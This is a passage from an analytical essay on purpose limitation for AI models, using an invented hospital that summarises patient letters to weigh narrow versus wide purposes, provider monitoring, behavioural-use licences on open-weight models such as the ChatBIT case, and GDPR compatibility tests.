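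Even a very wide purpose excludes some uses. If the purpose is "improving care", a hospital could summarise letters, look for dementia and decide which patients to see first, though the risks of these uses are very different. It could not sell the results to an insurer or use them to advertise private clinics. A wide purpose therefore gives some protection against outsiders with other aims, but very little against mistakes by well-meaning people.

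A narrow purpose blocks good uses, but the block is temporary if someone can widen the purpose. Suppose the dementia flags are accurate enough to bring earlier help to 30 patients a year. An eight-week review would delay that help for about five of them. This is a real loss, but the hospital may accept it to avoid frightening other patients with unreliable flags. The loss will be larger if the reviewers are slow, or if the paperwork deters doctors from proposing small but useful ideas.

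This solution works only when there are few enough cases to review, as in a hospital with 300 doctors. If a provider had 100 million users and one in 10,000 tried something outside the stated description each day, it would have 10,000 new uses to consider daily. A provider of that size largely has to choose between a narrow purpose that blocks too much and a wide one that excludes too little. It will usually do better to ban certain purposes and let its customers set narrower purposes for their own use.

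Another solution is to narrow the product. A company could use a general-purpose model to build a tool that takes in a letter and returns a summary with fixed headings, with no box for questions. Utah's acne system similarly limits what the software can do, whatever the underlying technology is capable of. The hospital's doctor could not have asked her follow-up question with such a tool, so she would probably not have discovered the dementia flags. Narrowing a product keeps its use within the stated purpose partly by making discoveries less likely, so a hospital has a reason to let a research group use the general model as well.

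### Seeing the purpose behind a request

A provider might receive a letter with the request "List every sign of memory loss." The request could come from a doctor, an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim, or a lawyer disputing a will. The wording is the same in all three cases, so a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish them.

Authorities that receive long written applications face a similar difficulty. Andacheh and colleagues expect that most applicants with a forbidden purpose will not mention it, and that an authority may find out only after someone has been harmed. Their example is a gambling company that studies addiction to keep people playing. Another company might use similar methods to develop a treatment for gambling addiction. To tell them apart, an authority would have to look at each applicant's business, the results it expects and the rules it works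 under. Andacheh and colleagues also suggest requiring applicants to sign a binding declaration that they will not use the data for certain forbidden purposes.

A provider can copy some of this. If it checks who its customers are and asks them what they will use the model for, it will know that the request about memory loss came from an insurer. Anthropic already does something similar before it relaxes its safeguards for security work. But a customer can lie, or build the model into a product for thousands of its own customers. A provider that monitors requests more closely has to read more patients' letters, which creates another privacy risk. Some contracts rule out monitoring, and Anthropic could not see what the Defense Department's users asked Claude.

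The provider's ignorance matters less if the user also has duties. A car-hire firm may not know how fast its customers are driving, but the speed limit still applies to them. The hospital knows why its doctors are searching letters, and it can discipline anyone who searches them on an insurer's behalf. A sensible division would have the provider check customers and block a few dangerous uses, while the deployer, here the hospital, enforced the detailed purpose.

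Duties on users work only if someone might discover a breach. The health-data law requires authorities to keep records, for at least a year, of what researchers do in the secure environment. A hospital could keep a similar record of each search and have someone outside the department inspect a sample. Biega found only one penalty case, which suggests that regulators alone would not be much of a deterrent.

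### Licences on weights that anyone can copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence with behavioural use clauses, which forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or medical advice. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) cites a study in which the share of models with such licences rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary for the Adoption of Responsible Licensing of AI* reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had these clauses by the end of 2023, including well-known models such as BLOOM, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion.

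Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about half of the models it looked at had no licence, so users can't easily tell what the developer permits. Checking is also difficult because there are so many models. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a scan of about 2.9 million on that site alone.

These counts show how many developers state restrictions, but not how many users obey them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* argues for better ways to measure this. Evidence of enforcement is scarce, and the best-known reported breach led to little more than a statement of disapproval.

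In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had further trained an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But Meta could not take the weights back, and Reuters noted that it had few ways to enforce its terms. Outsiders knew about the project because the researchers had described it in a paper, and a team that published nothing could have done the same work unnoticed.

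The case is weak evidence of serious harm, because the model was small even for its time and nobody outside the project had shown how useful ChatBIT was. It is much better evidence about the limits of licences. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A developer can therefore change the purposes its licence allows whenever it wants, and users who ignore the licence can carry on as before.

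Licences have some effect on users who worry about being sued. A hospital's lawyers would probably not let it use a model whose licence forbade medical advice, because a patient's lawyer might cite the licence in court after a mistake. The restriction would stop a cautious hospital that might have tested the model properly, but not a careless company in another country that nobody is likely to sue.

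Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules would be stronger than a licence because they would be law. A regulator could act against an insurer that misused a copied model even if the developer didn't care. But the regulator would still have to discover the misuse, and it would have no power over a foreign army. These limits support their proposal to decide between open release and hosted access before anyone can copy the weights, at least for models with a known dangerous use.

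### Hosted models, narrow products and open weights

Whether the premises hold depends on how people get access to a model:

| Premise | Hosted general-purpose model | Narrow product | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes must be described in advance | Yes, but a deployer can add new ones after review | Yes, and this is fairly easy | Yes, but nobody can update them for every user |
| New abilities create undescribed uses | Often | Less often, because the design limits what people can ask | Often |
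| Narrow purposes block too much and wide ones exclude too little | Mostly true for the provider, much less so for a deployer that reviews new uses | Mostly false | True for the developer, but a deployer can still set its own purpose |
| The provider can't see the purpose | Often, though it can check who its customers are | Less of a problem, since the product allows few purposes | Yes |
| Copies escape control | No, unless someone leaks the weights | No, if the provider hosts it | Yes |

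The argument is therefore convincing when a developer tries to bind every user of an open-weight model to one stated purpose, but it fails for most narrow products. For hosted general-purpose models, it shows that the provider can't bind users to a purpose on its own. A deployer can still bind its own staff to a purpose and change that purpose when it learns something new.

### Two purposes at the hospital

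The invented hospital holds the letters to treat patients, and its board authorised the model only to summarise them. The dementia flags are clearly outside the board's permission, but they may be compatible with the hospital's purpose in holding the letters.

If the hospital is in the EU and wants to search every patient's letters, the five parts of the GDPR's test support different conclusions. The link between the purposes is strong, since finding an illness is part of treating someone. The context is less favourable, because the waiting-room notice mentioned only summaries. The letters are sensitive, and a flag adds information that nobody had written down. The consequences range from earlier help to months of needless worry. The hospital could add safeguards, such as having a specialist check each flag, but two careful data-protection officers might still disagree. Asking each patient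 before the search would be fairer to patients and would leave the officers less to disagree about.

Research on the letters is easier to justify. A study of several thousand letters with a written plan, ethical approval and published results would probably benefit from the presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose. The doctors' trial on sixty letters might not qualify. The doctors were curious and reasonably careful, but they had no plan or approval and knew whose letters they were reading.

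The research group could also copy the health-data law's procedure for findings about individuals. A researcher who discovers something significant about someone's health tells the authority, which tells the organisation that supplied the data. That organisation informs the person or their doctor, in line with national law. People can ask in advance not to be told about such findings, but the three flagged patients who had never been assessed had no chance to do so.

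The trigger rule would already have kept new uses on hold until the board reviewed them. In January, the board could also have banned giving an insurer, employer or lender anything the model suggests about a patient. If an insurer had then asked in September for a list of flagged patients, the hospital would have had to refuse, even though no one knew of the flags when the board wrote the ban.

The board would also have to watch for function creep after approving the flags. A manager might propose using them to estimate how many nurses the wards will need, and a year later someone might suggest using them to decide who gets a hip operation. Even if the second proposal looks like another form of planning, the board should compare it with the original reason for allowing the flags, which was to get patients with dementia help sooner.

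These rules would bind the hospital's staff just as well if the hospital ran an open-weight model, because they depend on its authority over its employees. They would not bind an insurer that downloaded the same model and ran it on letters from applicants' own doctors. Only a law about what insurers may do with health information could protect those applicants, and a regulator would have to check that insurers obeyed it.
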